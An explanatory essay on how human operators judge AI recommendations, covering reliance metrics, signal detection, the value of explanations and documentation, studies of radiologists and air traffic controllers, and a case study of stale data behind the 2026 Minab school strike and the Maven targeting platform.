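# What information operators need to judge AI recommendations, and whether explanation interfaces supply it

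## The judgement an operator has to make

Much of the AI software that professionals use gives advice and leaves the decision to a person. Sepsis alerts are a typical case. Sepsis is a whole-body reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills, and its early signs, such as fever and confusion, also occur in many other illnesses. In 2017 a 285-bed hospital in the north-eastern United States began using TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), a program that reads the electronic patient record and raises an alert when the data point to sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes the page a doctor then sees. It lists the measurements the model used, with a star beside those that counted most for this patient. On the same page the doctor confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information comes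 in.

An operator is a person who receives an AI recommendation at work and must accept it, reject it, or check it first. The doctor is an operator, and so is a pilot with a proposed diversion on the screen or an office clerk with a machine-written reply to a customer. The time and effort needed to check a recommendation is its verification cost. The doctor has to walk to the bedside, or order a blood test and wait for the result, while other patients wait. After checking, the doctor still has to accept or reject the recommendation. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people can take part of a language model's output and leave the rest. The choice is therefore often made piece by piece, and each claim in a drafted report is a separate recommendation.

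The arrangement is common. In 2024, 71 per cent of American hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic records, most often to predict how inpatients would fare, according to the federal office for health technology policy (ASTP, 2025). But the European Data Protection Supervisor warns that the mere presence of a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes (EDPS, 2025). Much depends on whether that person can tell a right recommendation from a wrong one.

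### Four outcomes

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows fictional counts for one doctor who deals with 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, on three versions of the same screen: the alert alone, the alert with explanation panel A, and the alert with explanation panel B.

| | Bare alert | Panel A | Panel B |
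|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 60 | 76 | 76 |
| Right, rejected (under-reliance) | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong, accepted (over-reliance) | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong, rejected (error caught) | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| All recommendations accepted | 68 | 92 | 84 |
| Correct final decisions | 72 | 80 | 88 |
| Error detection rate | 60% | 20% | 60% |

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, which the doctor did 8 times with the bare alert. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct one, which the doctor did 20 times. The error detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, here 12 out of 20.

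The table omits cases where the system gives no alert. Henry and colleagues report that TREWS had a sensitivity of 82 per cent, so nearly one in five sepsis patients had no alert for a doctor to accept or reject. The table also omits what happens after an operator rejects a recommendation. If the only possible answers are "sepsis" and "no sepsis", rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but most tasks have more than two possible answers. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two people who sort images into 1,000 classes with a system that is right only 10 per cent of the time. Both always recognise when it is wrong, and then classify the image themselves. Avery, who is 80 per cent accurate alone, reaches 82 per cent with the system; Blake, who is 50 per cent accurate alone, reaches 55 per cent. Their results differ because Avery is better at classifying images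 without the system.

The definitions also depend on hindsight. In another example from Fok and Weld, two loan applications have identical details and receive the same forecast, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. A bank officer who follows both forecasts has relied well in one case and over-relied in the other. Fok and Weld would rather judge the officer's strategy, which should be to accept a recommendation when the system can be expected to do better than the person and reject it otherwise. That standard is fairer for a single decision, and certainly for assigning blame. A count based on outcomes is still useful to whoever runs the ward, because it shows how many wrong recommendations are accepted.

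### Accepting more and judging better

Suppose the hospital has the bare alert and is thinking of buying panel A. With the panel, the doctor's acceptances rise from 68 to 92 and her correct decisions from 72 to 80. Both figures would help sell the panel. But she is a worse safeguard against the system's mistakes, because she catches 4 errors instead of 12. She accepts 16 more right recommendations and 8 more wrong ones, and her total of correct decisions rises because right recommendations are so much more numerous. She would also get 80 correct by accepting every recommendation unread.

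With panel B, the doctor accepts fewer recommendations than with panel A but judges them better, accepting the same 76 right ones and catching 12 of the 20 errors. Overall accuracy ranks the two panels correctly, unlike the acceptance rate, but neither measure shows what distinguishes them. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same criticism of research practice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, arguing that how often people agree with a system, or switch to its answer, does not show whether they were right to do so.

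A high acceptance rate can even be a bad sign. Henry and colleagues report that clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. If those verdicts were correct, a doctor who confirmed every one of these alerts would have been wrong about most of them.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with picking out a signal from noise, separates two things that the acceptance rate runs together. One is how well a person can tell the two kinds of case apart. The other is a general leaning towards one answer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who watch for inaccurate and unfair outputs, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to checking AI-assisted work. The usual index of the ability to discriminate is

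d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, F is the share of right ones that she also rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A person who rejects right and wrong recommendations equally often scores zero. For the bare alert H is 0.60 and F is 0.25, so d′ is about 0.93. For panel A it is about 0.80, and for panel B about 1.90. Panel A, in other words, made the doctor more willing to accept and slightly worse at discriminating. Panel B roughly doubled her ability to discriminate.

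A leaning is not always a fault. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking in these terms and finds that a tendency to accept improves results when the system is more accurate than the person, and can harm them when the person is the more accurate of the two. How far to lean also depends on what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard rule. An operator should reject when the evidence in front of her is sufficiently more likely to accompany a wrong recommendation than a right one, and the ratio she should demand is

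(share right ÷ share wrong) × (stake in leaving a right one alone ÷ stake in catching a wrong one).

If 80 recommendations are right, 20 are wrong and the stakes are equal, the ratio is 4. If catching an error matters four times as much as leaving a right recommendation alone, the ratio drops to 1, and the doctor should reject recommendations far more readily.

Whether it is worse to accept a wrong recommendation or reject a correct one depends on the work. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats over-reliance as the worse error for ASHAs, community health workers in India. An ASHA who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, whereas one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. That argument is weaker for sepsis, because usual care misses the early cases and a doctor who dismisses a correct alert may delay treatment.

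Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show how easily describing reliance as "too much" or "too little" leads to contradiction. Suppose a doctor rejects 8 of a system's 80 right recommendations and 6 of its 20 wrong ones. She makes 78 correct decisions, fewer than the system would make alone, so she seems to rely on it too little. But 14 of her 22 mistakes come from accepting wrong recommendations, so she also seems to rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues deal with this by separating how often a person follows the system when the two disagree from how well she chooses when to follow it. If this doctor had still rejected 14 recommendations, but only wrong ones, she would have made 94 correct decisions. Advice to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would do little for her, because she needs help choosing which recommendations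 to reject.

### What operators have to go on

Help of that kind can come from the screen, from documents, and from the way the work is organised.

An explanation interface is the part of the screen that shows why the system recommends something, or what the recommendation is based on. The stars in TREWS are a simple example. The program replaces each of the patient's values with the population average, calculates how much the predicted risk changes, and stars the values that change it most. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes such backward-looking explanations from displays that show the operator what a system is currently doing. Its committee expected that, in fast military operations, explanations would mainly improve people's understanding for next time.

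Audit-based documentation is the written results of tests and reviews of a system. It includes model cards (short summaries of what a model is for and how it performed), labels, instructions for use and audit reports. In April 2026 the FDA (2026), the American medical device regulator, cleared a sepsis flag from Bayesian Health, a company that one of the TREWS researchers founded. The public summary of the clearance lists patients for whom the company has not validated the flag, including children, maternity patients and anyone who has had surgery in the past 90 minutes. Healthcare Dive reports that Cleveland Clinic is among the flag's users.

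Workflow integration is where and when the recommendation and its supporting information appear in the operator's work. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes how a team at Duke University Hospital, planning its own sepsis system, chose to send alerts to the hospital's rapid response nurses. Experience with an earlier tool had suggested that frontline staff, tired of alerts, might be the wrong people to receive more. The nurses had a better chance of acting on the same alert with the same explanation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a review of such systems, found that studies deal inconsistently with who gets the alert and at what threshold.

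The information comes in two kinds. Case-level information is about a single recommendation and includes the starred values, the time of the last blood test and how the patient looks. Some of it never enters the record, and an emergency physician told Henry and colleagues that the system "can't help you with what it can't see." System-level information is about how the system performs over many cases. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* gives results from 7,732 hospital encounters, in which the Bayesian Health flag appeared in 79.4 per cent of those with sepsis and stayed off in 89.5 per cent of the rest. Doctors cannot tell from these figures alone how often a flag is right, because that also depends on how common sepsis is. If 50 of every 1,000 encounters involved sepsis, about 40 flags would be right and about 100 would be wrong.

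An operator cannot get such numbers, or discover most failure modes, by studying a single patient. A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, with an identifiable cause and conditions. One widely used sepsis model identified 87 per cent of high-risk patients overall, but only 53 per cent before anyone had ordered a blood culture. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes this gap to the model having learned to follow clinicians' suspicions. An operator looking at any one of its warnings might have found it sensible.

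The doctor often needs to know about both the system and the patient. Knowing that nobody has validated a flag on patients fresh from surgery is useful only when she also knows that this patient left the operating theatre an hour ago. Similarly, a confidence figure of 70 per cent beside an alert is about one patient, but whether to believe it depends on the system's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. Calibration can be established only over a long run of cases.

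*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether a relevant cue is accessible, observable and timely from whether the person can detect it. For example, a hospital may have an excellent validation report that no night doctor has opened, and a screen may show a decisive blood value among forty others. The questions are then what an operator needs to know to judge a recommendation, and how much of that an explanation interface, audit-based documentation or a better-arranged routine can provide.

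## Listing the information that judgement requires

Operators who check every recommendation lose the time that the system saves, but if they check none, they let every error through. A simple calculation shows what they need to know to manage this trade-off.

### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the chance that a recommendation is right, L the loss if the operator accepts a wrong one, C the cost of checking, and d the chance that a check catches an error. A check prevents the loss only if the recommendation is wrong and the check reveals it, so on average it saves (1 − p) × d × L. It is worth doing when

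(1 − p) × d × L > C

Suppose a system is right 95 per cent of the time, each accepted error costs 1,000, and a check costs 20 and catches 80 per cent of errors. The average check saves 40, twice what it costs. Over 100 cases, an operator who checks nothing accepts five errors and loses 5,000. If she checks everything, she spends 2,000 and still misses one error, which brings the total to 3,000.

Now suppose that something on the screen divides the same 100 cases into 90 in which the system is right 99 per cent of the time and 10 in which it is right only 59 per cent of the time. The system still makes five errors, but the operator can check only the 10, because with these figures a check is worthwhile only where the chance of error exceeds 2.5 per cent.

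| Policy for 100 cases | Cost of checks | Loss from accepted errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check none | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Check all | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Check only the ten doubtful cases | 200 | 1,720 | 1,920 |

The information is worth 1,080 per 100 cases, or about 11 per case. If the time spent reading it is worth more than that, the operator does better to ignore it and check everything. Information has no value here unless it moves p enough to change what she does. For example, a panel that splits the cases into 50 at 96 per cent and 50 at 94 per cent is useless to her, because she should still check them all.

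Information can also change the other quantities. If a screen presents the evidence so that each check costs half as much, the total cost of checking everything falls from 3,000 to 2,000. If it instead raises the share of errors caught from 80 to 95 per cent, the total falls from 3,000 to 2,250. The loss, L, may also be higher for some patients. If a doctor knows that her patient is too frail to survive a wrong treatment, and this raises L to 4,000, even recommendations that are 99 per cent reliable are worth checking.

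The rule makes the simplifying assumption that a check never leads the operator to reject a correct recommendation. If checks overturned 1 per cent of correct recommendations, at a loss of 1,000 each, checking everything would cost 3,950. The rule also assumes that she knows p, which in practice is the hardest of the four quantities to estimate.

### What information adds to what the operator knows

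As in the example, decision theory defines the value of information as the best result a person could achieve with it minus the best she could achieve without it. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapt this definition to people who work with AI. They first calculate the best result anyone could get from knowing only a person's decisions, assuming that any information she uses will show up in them. They then add the new information and calculate again. The difference is what that information could still contribute. If a doctor already makes full use of blood pressure, a panel that highlights it contributes nothing.

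They tested the idea on 421 people recruited online, who estimated house prices from six features, first alone and then with an AI estimate. The researchers had disguised two of the features so that participants could not interpret them. One AI model used all six features and the other used only the four that people understood, but both had an average error of about 14 per cent. Averaged over all the displays, participants' errors fell by 6.24 percentage points with the six-feature model and 5.96 with the four-feature model. This small difference grew to 6.94 against 5.31 when the display highlighted the features through which the model added to what people already knew. With the six-feature model, participants did no better with an ordinary explanation of how each feature affected the estimate than with no explanation.

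The gap in participants' knowledge was artificial, and estimating house prices is a task for amateurs. Still, the experiment suggests that designers could start by collecting operators' unaided decisions and finding out what information those decisions miss. The paper also reanalyses judgements by 5,524 people on whether videos were fake. The AI's predictions carried about 65 per cent of the useful information available, and people's unaided judgements carried about 15 per cent. When people saw the predictions, their judgements still carried only about 30 per cent, so they left much of the information in the predictions unused.

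How much a system adds depends on who uses it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that a system can help a novice but add almost nothing for an expert who already has the system's information. Improving the system only at what the expert already does well adds little for her. But two weak pieces of evidence from different sources can together justify a decision that neither would justify alone.

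*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who has both the data of the case and the system's prediction. Software computes the explanation from those two things, and she can already draw every useful conclusion from them. If she has all the data that went into the prediction, the prediction adds nothing either. But this ideal reasoner also knows how often each outcome occurs with every combination of data and prediction, which no doctor does. An explanation can still help real people by drawing their attention to data they would overlook or misread, though it cannot supply a fact that the system never had.

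Their reanalysis of two earlier experiments shows how much the effect of explanations depends on the task. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, which they did poorly without help, and explanations raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. The 7-point gain came from highlighting words at random, so much of the benefit probably had little to do with what the highlights revealed about the review. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations told them little they had not already worked out, and none changed accuracy by more than 2 points.

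Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps when it lets a person verify the answer. Guo, Ustun and Hullman disagree, because a warning that the system is often wrong can lead an operator to rely on her own knowledge, even though it doesn't help her verify the answer in the case at hand. The checking rule allows for both views, since verifiable evidence makes a check easier or better and a warning about accuracy changes p.

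### Six kinds of information

The most direct guide to p is the system's track record on similar cases. Overall accuracy helps, but the saving in the example came from knowing which ten cases were doubtful. Cases are similar if they share the features that affect the system's accuracy, such as the patient's age or the language of a letter. Finer grouping leaves fewer cases in each group, and so weaker evidence about the group's error rate. Ten cases without an error are compatible with a true error rate as high as 26 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below the 2.5 per cent threshold takes about 120 cases without an error.

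Operators also need to know what input data a recommendation is based on and how old the data are. The National Academies note that data can be doubtful because some are missing, out of date or ambiguous, because the source is unreliable, or because two sources conflict. An operator can use this information without understanding the model. For example, if a warning about a patient's blood pressure is based on a reading from six hours ago, the nurse can take another.

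Checkable grounds are facts or passages that support the recommendation and that the operator can compare with something outside the system. They mainly affect how much effort the check takes and how well the operator can do it. If a drafted reply cites a contract clause, a clerk can look it up and see within a minute whether it supports the reply. If the interface instead shows that the model gave the customer's account history a weight of 0.4, she has nothing to look up.

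A confidence figure is the system's estimate of p, and is useful to the extent that it is well calibrated. Operators also need to see the alternatives, because a pilot who rejects a diversion to one airport has to choose another, and it helps to know whether the second-best option was nearly as good or far worse.

The operator also needs to know what the system was built to do and what it leaves out. A tool may accurately predict which patients will return to hospital but provide little information about which of them would benefit from a longer stay. A list of the inputs helps her see which of her own observations the system cannot have taken into account.

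Those observations are the sixth kind of information. The doctor may know that her patient's pulse is fast because he has just climbed the stairs. No supplier can put that fact on a screen or in a manual, but a good list of inputs makes it easier for her to see that it matters.

### What researchers and operators have asked for

Other lists start from trust or from awareness of the situation, and they overlap with this one. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on when people rely on machines, groups the grounds for trust under performance (what the automation does and how well it has done it), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). Lee and See also say that trust should have good resolution, meaning that it should rise and fall with what the system can do. An operator who checks the ten doubtful cases and leaves the other 90 alone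 has that kind of trust. Lee and See discuss how operators' confidence in their own ability affects reliance, but they don't include the operator's own knowledge among the three grounds.

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army, describes three levels of information about a software agent. The first covers the agent's current state, goals and plans. The second covers its reasoning and the constraints it considers. The third covers what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and the uncertainty. Army researchers have since used the levels to study people who manage several unmanned vehicles at once. Goals and plans matter a great deal to these operators, who have to anticipate what each vehicle will do next, but much less to a doctor with a single sepsis alert.

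The National Academies committee combined lists of this kind into one table. The committee says operators also need the raw data behind an assessment, the system's limits, the ways it might err, and its history, and that teams need to know who is doing which task. It noted that studies of such displays vary widely in what they show, and called for research on which information is most valuable. In one experiment the committee cites, adding uncertainty information to a display improved correct rejections of the agent's advice by 14 per cent and correct use of the advice by only 2 per cent. Lists like these are useful for finding omissions, but priorities come from the checking rule, under which an item is worth including if it changes which cases the operator checks or improves the check.

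Operators themselves describe the information they need rather differently. For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries for two to three and a half hours each. They asked each controller to imagine a busy sector in which an AI system detects a conflict between two aircraft and proposes to turn one and change the altitude of the other. They then went through 11 purposes that an explanation might serve.

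All eight controllers wanted explanations for writing reports, and seven wanted them for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted them for learning from the system, and six for understanding why it treated two similar conflicts differently. The controllers were divided on whether they needed explanations when they disagreed with the system, and one said, "mostly if I reject [the advisory], I don't need explanation." Five saw no need for an explanation when they doubted whether to trust a new system, some because they would not believe it anyway. When the advice matched their own assessment, all eight would accept it and seven said they needed no explanation.

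The controllers also ranked the purposes by importance. Safety came first, and reports and communication came last, even though controllers most wanted explanations for them. With only eight people, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. In live traffic, the controllers wanted something brief: safety margins, a few keywords, or a "Why?" button that highlights the relevant aircraft on the radar. The interviews show what controllers would welcome, but nobody had to judge any actual advice, so they cannot show what would help controllers catch errors. The controllers' lack of interest in explanations when they agree with the system is a particular concern because over-reliance often begins there. If the controller and the system have both missed the same aircraft, the controller will feel that the agreement confirms their judgement.

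### How experts combine their own knowledge with the system's

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured what happens when operator and system look at the same evidence. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays and estimate the probability of various abnormalities. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither. The AI system, a 2019 model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray, so radiologists who saw the history had information the system lacked. Many of the abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

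The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Statistically combining its estimates with a radiologist's own would have outperformed 86 per cent of them. The radiologists moved their estimates 18 per cent closer to the AI's predictions, but on average became no more accurate. Clinical history brought their estimates 4 per cent closer to the expert standard. This comparison may somewhat favour clinical history, because the five experts who set the standard had also seen it, but the main results held under several other ways of setting the standard.

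The average hides gains and losses that cancel out. The AI helped when it was nearly certain that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when its probability was somewhere in the middle. It also did harm when a radiologist, left alone, would have been confident that nothing was there. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues used the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients both with and without the AI. The model that best fitted their changes of mind was roughly

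log-odds with the AI = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × log-odds without it

Log-odds express probabilities in a form that lets us add up evidence. An ideal reasoner would give both terms a weight of 1 and would count the AI's prediction only for what it added to her own reading. The radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

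Underweighting alone would only have made the AI less helpful, because a radiologist would still have moved in the right direction, though not far enough. Counting the same evidence twice can move her in the wrong direction. Suppose an abnormality occurs in 10 per cent of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40 per cent, and the AI then gives 30 per cent. Because 30 is above the usual 10 per cent, the AI's figure looks like support for her suspicion. Treating it as a fully independent opinion would raise her estimate to 72 per cent, and using the weights in the formula would raise it to about 50. But the AI's figure is probably based on the same shadow, with less weight given to it than she gave, so she may need to lower her estimate.

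Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5 per cent of readings, treating the AI as independent led the radiologist in the wrong direction. In those readings, seeing the AI's prediction increased the average distance from the expert standard by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ideal reasoner given the same prediction would have reduced that distance by 0.085.

Before they began, these radiologists read about how the system was developed and how accurate it was, looked at 50 sample cases with its output, learned that it used only the X-ray, and had to pass a comprehension test. They therefore knew the system's track record and what it left out, but had no information on how far its evidence overlapped with theirs. The experiment showed them probabilities without explanations, so it did not test whether showing what the AI had reacted to would have helped. Agarwal and colleagues conclude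 that, unless training or design can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without it. Newer models may change how many cases should go to each. The risk of double counting remains wherever the operator and the system work from the same image, record or radar picture.

### Which failures information can expose

The table below lists failure modes and the information that would expose each one. "Screen" stands for an explanation interface and "document" for audit-based documentation. In some cases neither is enough, because the information is in the operator's head or nobody has collected it yet.

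| Failure mode | Information that would expose it | What can carry it |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses old or missing data | Time and source of each input, with gaps marked | Screen |
| A draft makes a claim that its source does not support | The passage behind the claim | Screen |
| The system performs badly on a group of patients or cases | Results for that group, and whether this case belongs to it | Document for the results, screen for the match |
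| The system repeats suspicions that staff already have | Accuracy before staff have acted, for example before they order a blood culture | Document |
| Stated confidence is too high | Stated confidence compared with outcomes over many cases | Document; a screen can then show a corrected figure |
| The system pursues a narrower goal than the operator | What its designers built it to predict or optimise, and what it ignores | Document, with a short reminder on the screen |
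| Accuracy has fallen since the last test, for example after a change of laboratory equipment | Recent results from the same workplace | Document if someone keeps measuring, otherwise neither |
| The decisive fact is not in the system's data | The operator's own observation | Neither; a screen can only list what the system used |
| Operator and system misread the same evidence | Evidence from another source, such as a further test or a colleague who has not seen the AI's answer | Neither |

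## Showing the data a recommendation rests on

A model that works as intended can still give bad advice if its data are wrong. Suppose a hospital program recommends a drug at 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. It recommends 1,230 milligrams for a patient whose record lists a weight of 82 kilograms. But that weight is two years old, and the patient now weighs 54 kilograms and should get 810 milligrams. If the doctor asks for an explanation, the screen shows the weight, the rule and the multiplication. This accurately describes how the program calculated the dose, but the dose is about 50% too high.

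An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model arrived at its output. The model works from the recorded data, but the right recommendation is the one it would make from the facts. If software computes the explanation from only the model and the recorded data, the explanation is the same whether or not those data match the facts. A doctor might notice a recorded weight of 820 kilograms, but a mistaken entry of 82 would look ordinary. The explanation may even do harm if its tidy arithmetic reassures her and she doesn't look at the patient.

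### Source, date, gaps and conflicts

The date of the weight would have been enough to make the doctor suspicious. She also needs to know where a value came from, because a weight measured on a hospital scale is more reliable than one the patient gave over the phone.

A record can have separate dates for the original observation, its entry into the system, and the latest review. Only the observation date shows how old the information is. A ten-year-old observation is still ten years old after a clerk confirms it without looking at anything new.

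How much the age of data matters depends on how fast the thing it describes changes. Suppose that 1 per cent of the buildings in a register change their use each year. About 10 of every 1,000 entries will be out of date after one year, and about 96 after ten. In the checking rule, learning that an entry is ten years old rather than one lowers p, the chance that a recommendation is right, from 99 per cent to about 90. Blood pressure can change within minutes, while a blood group hardly ever changes, so a screen that marks everything older than 24 hours would flag blood pressure readings too late and blood groups needlessly.

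Some programs fill in a missing measurement with a typical value, so an untested patient can look like one with a normal result unless the screen marks the value as missing. Operators also need to see when another record conflicts with the data used for the recommendation, so that they can find out which is right. The software can show the conflict only if it has access to both records.

### The strike on the school at Minab

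On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Torpey (2026) reports in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

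Anyone could have found out before the strike that the building was a school. It had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. It stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that show a wall appearing between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. The New York Times (2026) also examined satellite images and found that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field on the asphalt, and blue and pink paint on the walls.

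The American government has not accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, but in July acknowledged that "it is possible" old intelligence or a mistake by American forces had led to the strike, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission said the country had not taken every practical step to check that the building was a military target, a failure that "went beyond mere negligence".

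### What unnamed officials have said

Most of what the public knows about the failures inside the American military comes from people who spoke anonymously. Bloomberg published the fullest account on 18 September 2026, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Torpey summarises the failures those officials described as bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, and over-reliance on the Maven Smart System.

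Maven is a targeting platform made by the software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and proposes attack routes and munitions. Maven also uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes Claude's job as scanning and summarising documents, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

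American databases had listed the Minab compound as a military site for years. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes there and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the main database for developing targets. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. People who knew the investigation's preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency's code still marked the school as a military target when the agency passed it to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why.

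American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for additional confirmation. The Defense Department had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. According to Torpey, no member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. Even working without sleep, one person checking 1,000 sites in 48 hours would have had less than three minutes for each. TribLIVE reports that a Central Command spokesman, Tim Hawkins, denied that only one person was doing this work but gave no further details.

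CNN's sources gave Cohen and colleagues a different reason why nobody acted on the age of the data. They said critical databases contained warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) places these warnings inside the Pentagon's target-development platform. If this account is right, the people in charge already knew the data were old, and a more prominent date on the screen might have changed nothing.

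Both accounts could be true if the commanders who approved the targets saw warnings that Maven's users did not, but no public source confirms this. The warnings may also have been too general to help anyone choose which targets to check first. In the account Common Dreams relays, officials learned that the intelligence behind the target list as a whole was years old and "needed to be re-vetted".

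### Palantir's position and the changes to Maven

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government is primarily responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven.

Palantir has a point about where the error began, because the building was mislabelled long before anyone put it into Maven. In March, Albergotti's sources also blamed the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photographs. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. But a platform that works as specified can still make a bad record harder to spot if it presents a recommendation without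 the age of the information behind it. Some of Maven's users were also relying on a check that Palantir says was not the company's job.

After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features look for facts that would disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The features have reportedly caught some anomalies already. No published figures show how many errors they miss or how often they raise false alarms, so outsiders cannot judge how much to trust a target that has not been flagged. Users now have more reason to expect Maven to catch stale records, so they may check less themselves. If the features examine only records that Maven can access, they would still miss a note in an unconnected tool.

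### What is still unknown

Nobody has made public what Maven displayed about the Minab site, so we don't know whether its users saw a date, a source for the military label, or any reason for the recommendation. It is also unclear what part, if any, Claude played in choosing this target, and whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional procedure that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting in the first strikes of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

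After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. According to Cohen's sources, nobody had ordered this review by early July. A US official replied that the Pentagon's investigation was meant to replace it. Members of Congress say the officer in charge submitted a first version of the investigation's report in April, and in May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that senior officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November elections. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed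 by AI* (2026).

### Who had the missing information

If the published accounts are right, several people and organisations had information that could have saved the school. The table shows what would have got that information to the people choosing the targets.

| Missing information | Who had it | What would have delivered it |
|---|---|---|
| The building was now a school | Satellite image companies, Google Maps and the school itself | An automatic comparison of every target with recent images and public maps |
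| An analyst had noticed changes in 2019 | The analyst, and anyone using the same tool | A connection between that tool and the target database, and a screen that shows the conflict |
| The intelligence was years old | The managers of the target database and, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders | A date beside each target, and a rule that somebody must recheck old entries |
| Maven would not reliably flag stale records | Palantir and, presumably, the officials who managed its contracts | Documentation and training, with a reminder on the screen |
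| How much of the target list was out of date | Nobody, as far as is publicly known | An audit of a sample of entries |

The analyst's remarks were in a separate tool, so a better screen alone could not have shown them. Connecting the databases would have made the remarks available, but somebody would still have had to match them to the right building and decide whether the analyst was correct.

The order of the checks mattered too. For targets selected in advance, Albergotti writes, human reviewers usually look over each one in the final 24 to 48 hours and can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images if they notice something odd. But a reviewer who has only the old image has little reason to think anything is odd, so the targets that most need the comparison may never get it. Running it on every target would solve that problem.

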